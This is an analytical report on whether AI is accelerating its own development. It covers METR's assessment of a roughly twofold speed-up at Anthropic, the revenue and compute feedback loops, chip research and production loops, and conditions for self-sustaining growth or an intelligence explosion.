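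Anthropic was also cautious publicly. Its August risk report acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below twofold. The company thought this more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version.

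METR had access to Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, interviewed its staff, and published the results on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judged the speed-up to be about twofold, and Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3.

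METR's best guess, which Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) also reports, is that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. METR was confident that training compute had not started to grow faster. Hiring, new data or a single research breakthrough could have started the speed-up, but METR didn't think those factors could explain why it had lasted.

Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's staff disagreed about some of it. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that the doubling could be overstated for two reasons. It may apply only to well-specified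 tasks that a computer can grade, or Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent rise look steeper. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the conclusions. In a response quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, he wrote that AI was speeding up the company's work but that the size of the effect was hard to judge.

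The doubling is consistent with the steady ECI record. METR's data include three models that Anthropic finished training between July and October but had not released, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone don't clearly show the acceleration. Epoch AI's record also follows whichever developer is ahead, so one company can speed up for a while without changing the record's slope. If the doubling is real and Anthropic releases models of this quality, the record should soon steepen.

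It would also mean that AI does far more at Anthropic than write code quickly. If training compute grew no faster than before, better algorithms and data must account for the whole increase. With the values in the calibration, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow about 30-fold a year instead of threefold, which is about three times as fast on a logarithmic scale. Faster coding alone, as in the earlier example of the fast typist, could not come close to that. Either AI is improving the choice and design of experiments, or Anthropic's benchmarks reward a narrow kind of progress that these formulas wrongly count as general efficiency.

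Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Anthropic meets it when capabilities progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic states that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold, but agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from them were low.

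### How a weak loop can double the rate of progress

Even if AI doubled a company's rate of progress, that would not show that the acceleration is self-sustaining. The test is whether progress would keep accelerating if outside inputs stopped growing, and Anthropic's are still growing.

Suppose the loop has a strength of 0.5 and that staff and chips keep growing at their usual pace. Each unit of progress that this growth would have produced by itself brings back half a unit through better AI, which brings back another quarter, and so on. The total is two units. Progress is twice as fast for as long as the outside inputs keep growing, and it slows down if they stop. In general, a loop weaker than 1 multiplies the long-run growth of capability by

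1 / (1 − strength)

A speed-up of 1.9 implies a strength of about 0.47, or 0.42 if AI accounts for only 80% of the increase. METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 corresponds to strengths between 0.23 and 0.67. These values, which are based on benchmark scores, are close to the 0.56 derived from engineers' opinions in the survey. The agreement should add only limited confidence, because both methods use the same simple model and data from a single company.

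The formula also assumes that growth has settled at its new rate. If the effects of better AI have not yet fully passed through the loop, the true strength is higher than 0.47. It is lower if part of the speed-up came from a one-time change, such as a company moving a large share of its chips to coding agents.

The most recent self-reports suggest that the loop's strength may still be rising, but not that it has reached 1. Anthropic employees using the most capable internal model told METR that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The figures come from informal Slack polls and interviews, so they should be treated with at least as much caution as the fourfold figure. Even if they are accurate and carry over fully to research effort,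 a doubling passes the 15% threshold only if the two models are less than about 4.5 ECI points apart. At twice the usual rate of progress, Anthropic would gain that many points in about two months.

Cotra points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year. The acceleration compounds only if the loop keeps getting stronger. At a constant strength of 0.47, the speed-up stays near twofold. Mowshowitz considers Anthropic several months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario and sees no clear bottleneck. METR also found no evidence of significant bottlenecks, although a shortage of experimental compute might not show until there are many more AI researchers.

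But progress could become very fast even if the loop's strength stays below 1. Increasing its strength from 0.5 to 0.75 would raise the long-run speed-up from twofold to fourfold, and at 0.9 it would be tenfold. In August 2025, METR asked experts and experienced forecasters how likely it was that the growth of effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029. The experts' median answer was 20% and the forecasters' was 8%. In this model, a tripling would require a strength of only about 0.67.

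## How do sales and use of AI pay for better AI?

Developers can afford more chips each year largely because their models have improved. In this deployment loop, better models bring in revenue and investment that pay for chips (the money chain), and customers' use of the models produces records that developers can use to improve them (the data chain). The estimates of the research loop leave out this effect on chips because they treat growth in chips as independent of how good AI is.

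Neither chain requires AI to do research. In Cunningham and colleagues' equations, capability could accelerate through the money chain alone, without better algorithms, if each improvement brought in enough money to buy the compute for a larger one.

### From a better model to more chips

Revenue is the easiest part of the chain to measure. *An update on AI's most important number* (Josh You and Lynette Bye, Epoch AI, 2026) puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (recent revenue extrapolated to a full year) at $6.5 billion at the start of 2025, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion in August 2026. Technology companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue very rarely double it in a year.

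Sales can respond to a better model within months. Anthropic's annualised revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, soon after the release of Claude Opus 4.5, and You and Bye suggest that coding agents had just passed a threshold of usefulness. A disappointing model has the opposite effect. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of September and still about $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below its own target. The Wall Street Journal, as NDTV Profit's *Is AI Boom Hitting A Wall?* relays, put much of this down to the weak debut of OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2. (Some earlier reports had given about $70 billion for September. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Faces $20 Billion Annualized Revenue Gap*, attributes the difference to method.)

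Both companies' 2026 figures are unaudited. Anthropic's come from its filing for a stock market listing, as summarised in The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* and Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). OpenAI's come from press reports of what it told investors, and these differ. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) gives an operating loss of $10.9 billion for the third quarter, while Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, cites $13.5 billion from the Financial Times. OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 were leaked, as Cape Fear Advisors describe in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The figure for OpenAI's future compute comes from Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*.

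| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2025 | $4.6 billion | $13.1 billion |
| Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | About $10 billion |
| Operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 | $0.6 billion | $10.9 billion or $13.5 billion |
| Spending on compute | About $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 | Close to half of $34 billion in total costs for 2025 went to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier |
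| Future spending on compute | About $900 billion in commitments | $856 billion planned |

The revenue figures aren't quite comparable. When customers buy through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and OpenAI counts only its own share.

Spending on compute follows revenue with a delay. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times what it had been a year earlier, but its spending on compute was less than four times as high, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Spending then began to catch up, and in the third quarter alone Anthropic spent more on compute than in the whole first half. When its spending commitments stood at $895 billion, only about 8% fell due within 12 months, and about half before the end of 2030.

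A developer that needs computing capacity quickly can rent it for a short period at a higher price. Anthropic took on $5 billion of such capacity in the third quarter. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that this capacity cost significantly more than multiyear contracts would have and was a main reason Anthropic went from an operating profit back to a loss.

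The last step, from compute to capability, has the best estimate, an elasticity of about 6.5 from the calibration of the research loop. A training run takes months. If chips are available to rent, the earnings from a successful model could perhaps pay for a better one within a year. The whole process takes longer if a supplier first has to build the data centre.

### Spending revenue before it arrives

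OpenAI expects revenue of $35 billion in 2026 and expects to use up another $45 billion in cash, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI revoit ses chiffres à la hausse* (2026), so sales would cover less than half of its roughly $80 billion in spending. For 2027 the company forecasts revenue of $105 billion and a cash outflow of $40 billion, which would raise that share to nearly three-quarters. The 2027 forecast looks ambitious after two months without growth.

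Anthropic comes much closer to covering its costs from revenue, but it too has raised far more than it has earned. Its stock market listing on 19 November and a private sale of shares brought in $107.3 billion (Asianet Newsable, *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*, 2026). A small part went to the co-founders. The total is about three times Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of the year, and the company plans to spend some of the money on compute.

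Outside capital lets the loop run faster than sales alone would allow, because a company that raises money against next year's expected revenue can train next year's model now. But budgets can then change even when the models haven't. Investors who take one good model as a sign of many more to come may increase a developer's budget by far more than its revenue has grown, then cut it while revenue is still rising if they lose faith. Cunningham and colleagues include how much financing responds to capability in their list of numbers that nobody has credibly estimated.

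Some of the capital comes from companies that make chips or rent out computing power. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and Google has committed up to $40 billion, while Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon and about $114.5 billion with Google. Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC joined Google in the private sale of shares. Part of this money will return to the investors as payment for compute. The feedback loop is still real, because models will train on the chips, but the arrangement makes developers' budgets depend on how well their suppliers are doing, which in turn depends on developers' orders.

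Investors' confidence in AI fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. Companies around the world issued $113 billion of AI-related debt in June and only $23 billion in September, according to Parekh's *AI: The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (2026). By 25 November, investors demanded a yield of almost 18% on bonds from CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, and Anthropic's shares had fallen as much as 11% below the price it had sold them for the week before. CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026) also mentions tariffs, inflation and the US midterm elections, so concern about AI wasn't the only cause. The cause was clearer on 4 December, when shares in Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom each dropped around 8% in morning trading after investors learned that OpenAI's revenue had stalled.

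The change has already affected OpenAI, which had hoped to raise $30 billion, then lowered its target to $20 billion, but had secured only about $15 billion. Anthropic warns in its filing that its partners may be unable to raise the money for the chips they have agreed to provide.

Even so, a loss of confidence would not stop the loop at once. OpenAI had more than $100 billion in cash at the end of September, enough to last over two years at the rate it expects to use up cash in 2027. Anthropic has to pay for much of its contracted capacity whether it uses it or not. Chips already ordered would keep arriving for a while, and developers would keep using them to improve their models.

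### Fifteen points in, fifteen points out

How strong is the money chain? In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind AI 2027, fitted a curve to the revenue of the leading AI company and its models' capability. Revenue had risen tenfold for every 15 ECI points. The group used the curve to forecast when AI will automate coding, but it also supplies the missing input for a rough estimate of the loop:

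ln 10 / 15 × 6.5 ≈ 1.0

A gain of 15 points brings ten times the revenue. If spending on training keeps pace with revenue and prices don't change, that revenue buys ten times the training compute, which adds about 15 more points. Each improvement therefore funds another of about the same size, which puts the loop at the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration.

A simple check supports the input. Epoch AI scores the best model of December 2024, OpenAI's o1, at 142.7, and the AI Futures Project put the level in August 2026 at 161. During that 18-point rise, the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew about 16-fold, which again gives 1.0. Other choices of company and period give quite different values.

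| Revenue | Growth in revenue | Rise in the index | Implied strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic together, end of 2024 to August 2026 | 16-fold | 18 points | 1.0 |
| OpenAI, August 2025 to September 2026 | 3.8-fold | 17 points | 0.5 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 to first half of 2026 | 14-fold | About 14.5 points | 1.2 |
| Anthropic, second to third quarter of 2026 | 1.5-fold | About 3.6 points | 0.7 |
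| Leading company, as the AI Futures Project expects | 5- to 7-fold a year | 15 points a year | 0.7 to 0.8 |

Anthropic's figure of 1.2 includes the gains it made as it overtook OpenAI, so the combined figure of 1.0 is a better guide to how much customers in general will pay for better AI. Even 1.0 is probably too high for the two companies together.

The main reason is that revenue would have grown even if the models had not improved. People take time to hear about a new product, try it and reorganise their work around it. You and Bye expect that if progress had stopped in August 2026, revenue would almost certainly have kept growing for a while. The fitted curve can't separate the effect of gradual adoption from that of capability, because the index has risen in nearly a straight line since late 2024. Anything else that grew tenfold every 13 months over the same period would fit the index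 just as well. If half of the growth, measured on a logarithmic scale, came from gradual adoption, the strength of the loop would be 0.5.

Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much as before, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), so new customers don't explain all of the company's sales growth. But the figures don't show whether existing customers spent more because Claude could do harder work or because more of their programmers had started using it.

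The size of the market also limits revenue growth. You and Bye calculate that if revenue kept growing tenfold every two years, it would equal today's world economy in about six years, which they don't consider a reasonable forecast. Growth already shows some signs of slowing. Anthropic's revenue rose by about 144% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, and by 47% from the second to the third. This might be a pause before another threshold like the one coding agents passed. After ChatGPT launched, OpenAI's revenue grew from $28 million in 2022 to an annual rate of $1 billion in 2023. Growth then slowed to about threefold in 2024, and coding agents later started another surge.

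The estimate also assumes that compute rises as fast as revenue, but it has risen more slowly. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* says the leading companies' revenue grows about 4 to 5 times a year and their compute 3 to 4 times. At the middle of those ranges, each extra 1% of revenue comes with about 0.8% more compute, which lowers the strength from 1.0 to 0.8. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 would lower it to about 0.5, although that is partly due to the delay between earning money and receiving chips. The AI Futures Project notes that its curve also ignores the share of compute that serves customers and the profit margin on serving them. These matter only if they change. For example, if a developer must use a growing share of its chips to serve customers, its training compute will grow more slowly than its revenue.

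However, the calculation covers only training compute. Revenue also pays for experiments and for AI agents that do research, which Cunningham and colleagues count separately in the total over all loops. Investors may also increase budgets faster than revenue grows, as they did for most of the past three years. So 1.0 is an upper estimate for this chain alone, and customers' money could contribute more than this chain does. For training compute alone, a value between 0.3 and 0.8 seems reasonable, but there is very little evidence for where in that range it falls.

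### When rivals want the same chips

Cunningham and colleagues assume that a single firm can buy more chips "without substantially altering factor prices". That is a fair assumption for a small company but a poor one for OpenAI or Anthropic, each of which already uses computing power equal to more than a million Nvidia H100 chips.

Suppose the supply of chips is fixed for a year and prices adjust until all of them are sold. One developer and its main rival each spend $30 billion, and everyone else spends a total of $40 billion. If the developer doubles its budget, total spending rises to $130 billion. The developer's share of the chips rises from 30% to about 46%, so it gets about 54% more chips for twice the money. The rival's share falls from 30% to about 23%, although its budget hasn't changed.

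If the rival also doubles its budget, the first developer ends up with only 25% more chips than it started with. If everybody doubles their spending, prices double and nobody gets more chips. The strength of the money chain therefore depends on whether we measure it for one company or for the whole industry. A successful developer can turn revenue into compute quite effectively, but some of the compute it gains is compute that others lose. Adding up the loops of individual companies would therefore count some chips twice.

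Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total supply of compute grows about 3.3-fold a year. But the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew at an annual rate of about 7.5-fold in the first eight months of 2026, and there are signs that some of the extra money went into higher prices for compute. Anthropic paid a premium for short-term capacity, which reduced its revenue per dollar of compute. OpenAI describes its hardware costs as unprecedented.

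Long contracts protect a developer from being outbid, which is one reason to sign them years ahead. In February 2026 OpenAI gave investors a target of about $600 billion for compute, and by July its plan had grown to $856 billion. If a rival waits until it has the revenue, others may already have reserved much of the capacity. These orders also encourage suppliers to build more factories and data centres, so rivals lose most in the first year or two and may benefit from the larger supply after that.

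The big cloud companies Google, Amazon and Microsoft sell computing power to Anthropic, resell its models and compete with it. Google DeepMind can't use a chip that Google rents to Anthropic. But Google collects the rent and owns 13.7% of Anthropic, so it profits from Anthropic's success even if its own models fall behind.

### What developers learn from use

A model that people find useful can also generate data for training the next one. Suppose a programmer asks an AI agent to fix a bug, rejects its first attempt, accepts the second and runs the tests. The record of that session contains a realistic task, a failure, a success and a way to tell them apart. If the customer's contract allows it, the model's developer can train the next model on that record, and the new model may then attract more programmers. Developers also pay experts to write and grade answers, through suppliers such as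 Surge AI and Scale AI.

Customers produce the records as they work, so collecting them takes no extra time. Turning them into training material probably takes weeks, and developers can't use that material until the next round of training. This chain has no equivalent of the 1.0. Cunningham and colleagues found hardly any estimates of what developers spend on data, and their full condition is still missing several elasticities, including how much capability rises with data.

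The argument that having many customers gives an AI developer a data advantage depends on good data being scarce, so that rivals can't easily buy what those customers provide. Cunningham and colleagues cite Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2025) and Millidge (2025) for the possibility that a lack of good data will hold back progress. They also cite Farboodi, Koh and Xia for the idea that a growing AI economy produces more data. But research by Ho and colleagues (2024) suggests that most algorithmic progress gets more out of each piece of data, in which case data need not become a bottleneck and having more of it would matter less. The AI Futures Project assumes that progress on data keeps pace with progress on algorithms. One of its forecasters guesses that dropping this assumption would make the group's forecast dates slightly later.

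Anthropic overtook OpenAI in sales in 2026, largely through its coding tool, even though OpenAI had more users. ChatGPT has about 100 million paying customers, who make up 8.5% of its weekly users, so around 1.2 billion people use it each week. Anthropic's rise is evidence against a general advantage from having the most users and the most records of use, but some kinds of use could still give a company an advantage. A programmer's session, with code and tests, may be far more useful for training a model than a thousand casual conversations.

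A developer also can't keep everything it learns from its customers to itself. Its records are private, but rivals can pay to use the model trained on them and then train their own models on its answers, which is called distillation. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) from its exchanges with Anthropic's Claude. Developers have distilled R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with only about 4 billion tokens. The exchanges that give a competitor training data can also bring Anthropic revenue to spend on chips, although it hasn't disclosed how much.

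Epoch AI thinks that, even with distillation, developers will still need to run their own large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. Where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and much of programming, a developer can produce new training data this way by using more compute, without any data from customers. Sales then contribute to the training data mainly by paying for that compute. Records of use are harder to replace for tasks that only an experienced person can judge, such as whether a legal strategy was sound or a financial model left out something important. A developer with many professional customers may have an advantage on these tasks if the customers let it learn from their work.

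## What happens when research, sales and chip-making loops run together?

Estimates so far put the strength of the research loop at about 0.56 and that of the money chain between 0.3 and 0.8. At those strengths, neither could sustain acceleration alone, but the two together might. Both also depend on the supply of chips, since extra revenue buys more computing power only if someone makes the chips. AI may eventually help make them too.

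### Better chips and more chips

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, divides the hardware loop in two. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over the research and design work at companies such as Nvidia, which designs chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which builds machines for the factories. The same factories then make better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run the factories, and even mine the raw materials, so the number of chips grows. The paper's third loop, software, is the research loop plus improvements in training data. The paper doesn't treat sales as a loop.

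They expect AI to take over software research first, because the work is entirely virtual and AI companies can produce the necessary training data by watching their own staff. Chip research would come next. It is also mostly thinking, but its experts don't work at AI companies, pass on much of their knowledge through apprenticeship, and need physical experiments to test their ideas. Factory work would come last because it involves a huge variety of physical tasks and robotics has advanced slowly.

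The delays get longer in the same order. Training a new leading model takes about three months, and improvements made after training take much less time. Factories can start making a new chip design within weeks, but at recent growth rates it would take about 12 months to make as many chips as already exist. A new factory takes years. Since the earlier loops would probably keep running when a later one started, the authors describe three plausible kinds of intelligence explosion.

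| Explosion | Loops involved | Slowest step | Odds that the last loop sustains acceleration alone | Odds for all its loops together | Possible growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Software | Training a model (months) | 50% | 50% | 10^12-fold |
| AI-technology | Software, chip technology | Making a stock of new chips (many months) | 65% | 75% | 10^18-fold |
| Full-stack | Software, chip technology, chip production | Building factories (years) | 80% | 90% | 10^23-fold |

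All these numbers are very rough, and those in the last column are guesses about where physical limits would stop growth. If capability keeps rising with effective compute as it has recently, software improvements alone could raise it by about four jumps the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

A software explosion would be the most sudden, but the others could happen without it. In a scenario the authors call gradual, software and chip research together cannot sustain acceleration. Progress starts at roughly the pace of 2020 to 2024 and speeds up as AI and robots expand the chip industry. AI far beyond human ability would then arrive only after a long industrial build-up. The authors say this possibility has received little strategic attention.

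### Where the odds come from

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) explain the percentages in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, which they call a rough research note. For each loop, they assume that AI already does all the work and ask how many times output doubles when the total input doubles. Progress accelerates if output doubles more than once. For software and chip research, this number is the return to research, λ/β.

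For software, the measured returns fall on both sides of 1. They are about 1.4 for image recognition, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard kind of optimisation problem), 0.8 for computer chess and 3.5 for automated problem solvers. An estimate that allows for scarce experimental compute, and for AI becoming more capable as well as more efficient, is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Odds of 50% seem fair given that uncertainty. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite somewhat higher central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 across three branches of AI research. They calculate that if the return stayed at that level after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

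Chips have a better record. Each doubling of all the inputs to hardware research has produced about five doublings of the computing power that a dollar buys. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill assume that human thinking makes up 60% of those inputs, which reduces the figure to 3 for AI labour. They double it to 6 because more computing power also makes AI more capable, then cut it to about 4 because the easiest improvements have already been made. They make a further cut because experts believe that today's chip technology is approaching fundamental limits. Their odds of only 65%, despite an estimate of about 4, suggest that they strongly distrust the estimate, which is reasonable because the trend may be about to end.

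The argument about chip production uses almost no data. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, factories and chips, so output at least doubles when input doubles. If the robots improve robot design even slightly, output more than doubles. Scarce raw materials could reduce the return, but innovation has so far more than made up for scarcity. Trammell and Korinek reach a similar conclusion about whole economies in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*. They find that automating production, so that machines can make copies of themselves, would dramatically raise growth even without automated research, while automating research alone might not.

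So the odds rise from 50% to 80% as the condition behind them gets further from being met. AI already writes most of the code at some AI companies, but the 80% applies only once robots can build and run a chip factory by themselves, and they are nowhere near able to do that. None of the odds allow for regulation or conflict.

The combined odds depend on whether the loops tend to fail together. If the loops were independent, the chance that software or chip technology could sustain acceleration alone would be about 83%, and adding chip production would raise it to about 97%. The authors' estimates are lower, at 75% and 90%, because they think the loops share weaknesses. For example, all three loops would be weaker if greater intelligence helped research very little.

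### How to add loops

Loops can also succeed together when each would fail alone. Suppose AI does all the research on both software and chips, and 1% more research eventually makes software 0.6% more efficient and chips 0.7% faster. Together, these improvements let the same budget run 1.3% more AI researchers, which exceeds the initial 1% increase. As before, we multiply the elasticities along each path and add the products.

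The sum needs more care when several stocks accumulate and each affects the others. Cunningham and colleagues track five: algorithmic efficiency, data, training compute, experiment compute and inference compute. Two stocks with invented numbers are enough to show the problem.

| | With 1% more algorithmic efficiency | With 1% more chips |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly improvement in algorithms rises by | 0.5% | 0.8% |
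| Monthly delivery of new chips rises by | 0.2% | 0.5% |

Each stock's effect on its own growth is 0.5, well below 1. To find their combined effect, we can use a mix of increases to which both stocks respond in the same proportion, here 2% more efficiency and 1% more chips. Improvements in algorithms then rise by 0.5 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8%, and chip deliveries rise by 0.2 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.9%. Both responses are 0.9 times the increases that caused them, and 0.9 is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix formed by the four numbers. Additions to each stock grow by less than the stock itself, so percentage growth slows.

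Now suppose better algorithms become more useful for earning money to buy chips, and the 0.2 rises to 0.45. The balanced mix becomes 4% more efficiency and 3% more chips, and the responses are 4.4% and 3.3%. The eigenvalue is 1.1, so growth accelerates, although neither stock's effect on its own growth has changed. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) develops the general theory, in which acceleration sustains itself if the largest eigenvalue exceeds 1.

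The loops add up to 1.22. Efficiency's effect on itself contributes 0.5, and the first round trip through chips contributes 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.36. The extra chips then help to pay for more chips, which help to pay for more again, so the round trip adds half of 0.36, then a quarter, and so on, for a total of 0.72. Counting only the first round trip would give 0.86, which is too low. The full sum differs from the eigenvalue, but both pass 1 at the same point.

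### The estimates combined

By the same reasoning, Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition with three terms. In simplified notation, acceleration sustains itself if

R·a·c + y·(c + d) + R·c·y·s > 1

R is the return to research. The other letters, except s, are elasticities:

- a is the response of research effort to AI capability.
- c is the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency, which they assume is the same as its response to training compute.
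- d is the response of capability to data.
- y is the response of revenue to capability.
- s is the share of research effort that comes from compute, whether for experiments or for running AI researchers.

The term R·a·c is the research loop. The term y·(c + d) is the deployment loop, in which revenue pays for training compute and brings in data. The last term joins the two loops, because revenue also pays for research compute, which improves algorithms. The condition assumes that additions to compute and data rise in proportion to revenue, and that neither the deployment loop nor the direct effect of existing algorithms on further improvement is self-sustaining.

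The estimates already made supply most of the values. The research loop is 0.56. The revenue figures implied at most about 1.0 for y·c, and we can call the fraction of this that is real *f*. Part of it is not, because revenue also grows through gradual adoption and because some of the extra money only raises the price of chips. Nobody has measured the effect of data, so it counts as zero here. If compute accounts for two-thirds of research spending and the return to research is 1, the last term is two-thirds of *f*. The total is then

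0.56 + f + 0.67f

and it passes 1 when *f* exceeds about a quarter. The plausible range for *f* was 0.3 to 0.8, which puts the total between about 1.1 and 1.9.

This would mean that AI development has already passed the threshold, but two of the inputs contradict each other. The 0.56 is calculated as if engineers' productivity were all of research effort, while in the last term compute supplies two-thirds of it. If engineers count for one-third, the research loop falls to 0.19, and *f* has to exceed about a half for AI development to pass the threshold. The return to research matters even more than before because it appears in two of the terms.

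| Engineers' share of research effort | Return to research | Research loop | *f* needed to reach 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 1 | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| One-third | 1 | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| One-third | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| One-third | 2.1 | 0.39 | 0.25 |

A return of 2.1 corresponds to the highest published estimate of algorithmic progress, tenfold a year. The return could be 0.5 if research effort has been growing much faster than algorithms have improved. Two of the four thresholds fall inside the plausible range for *f* and the other two are just below it, so we can't tell from this calculation whether the total is above or below 1.

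The answer may also differ between one company and the industry. The two leading developers' revenue is growing about 7.5-fold a year and the world's supply of AI compute about 3.3-fold, so each 1% increase in revenue comes with roughly 0.6% more chips. If gradual adoption accounts for half of the revenue growth, *f* is about 0.3 for the industry, which is too low for the total to pass 1 with engineers at one-third and a return of 1. A single successful company could push its own total past 1 by outbidding its rivals for chips, even while the industry's total stays below 1. This can't continue indefinitely, because eventually there would be no more chips to win from rivals.

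The total leaves out AI's help with chip design, which could matter even if that help is small. If each additional ECI point made chip researchers just 1% more productive, this loop would add 3 × 0.01 × 6.5, or about 0.2, where 3 is how strongly computing power responds to their work. The 1% is an assumption, because there is no comparable measurement for chip researchers, and the 3 comes from a past trend that may not continue.

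Cunningham and colleagues consider another omitted loop, in which AI makes models cheaper to run, so the same chips can run more AI researchers. This loop would also add to the combined strength of the others, so it could push a system that is just below the threshold over it. METR's experiments suggest that the loop is weak for now. Agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small open-source language model, and found the first improvements cheaply. Their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run, while spending on human labour produced gains for longer, at an estimated $2,500 for each 1% increase in speed. The agents' results come from a single run.

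Even a reliable total would not measure speed. Suppose the total is 1.2, so that each improvement leads to one 1.2 times as large on the next trip round the loop. If a trip takes six months, the eighth trip ends after four years and brings an improvement about 4.3 times as large as the original. If a trip takes four years because someone has to build a factory, the improvement is only 1.2 times as large by then. The combined total mixes fast and slow trips, so even if it is above 1, progress over the next year or two might look like that of a research loop too weak to sustain itself.

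### A singularity within six years

In a model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, progress in one field makes research in others more productive, and higher economic output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh the tendency for ideas to get harder to find. In their simple simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating only 5% of other sectors leads to a growth singularity within six years.

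The 5% is less important than it sounds, because most of the effect comes from automating software research. In a rough version of the adding rule that uses Forethought's estimates instead of the model's own parameters, fully automating software research contributes 1.2. Chip research has a return of about 4, so automating 5% of it adds 0.2, for a total of 1.4. If the return to software research were 0.7, well inside the range of 0.4 to 3.6, the total would be 0.9 and there would be no explosion.

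The date of a singularity also depends heavily on the total return. In Jones's equation, suppose λ is 0.6, compute is fixed and algorithmic efficiency is initially growing at a rate of threefold per year. A total return of 1.4 then leads to a singularity after about 5 years, a return of 1.2 after about 9, and a return of 1.1 after about 17. If automation doubled the initial pace, these times would halve. A forecast of six years therefore requires fairly precise knowledge of quantities whose published estimates differ several-fold.

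The simulation takes full automation of software research as an input, so its result is not evidence about whether or when that automation will happen. The paper does find that an explosion can still happen when there are tasks AI can't yet do, if automation of those tasks advances fast enough. Chan and colleagues point out that there are no empirical data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would slow progress.

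Ord's objection also applies here, because a literal singularity requires trips round the loop to become almost instantaneous. If a new chip factory takes three years to build, only two trips round the chip production loop fit into six years, against 24 for a software loop that takes three months. In practice, "singularity within six years" can mean only that growth becomes extremely fast by then, and almost all of the acceleration would have to come from software and perhaps chip design. The simulation is much better evidence that a small contribution from other sectors can strengthen a software loop than that it can replace one.

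### Who gains from which explosion?

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill argue that the type of explosion affects who gains power. The owners of existing AI chips and the best algorithms would control a software explosion. It would most likely happen in the United States and, if large enough, could put one country or even one company far ahead. An AI-technology explosion would also depend on Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which have important parts of the chip industry. A full-stack explosion would spread power most widely, because it also needs mining, construction and energy. China and the Gulf states could do well in a full-stack explosion, since they can expand their industry quickly.

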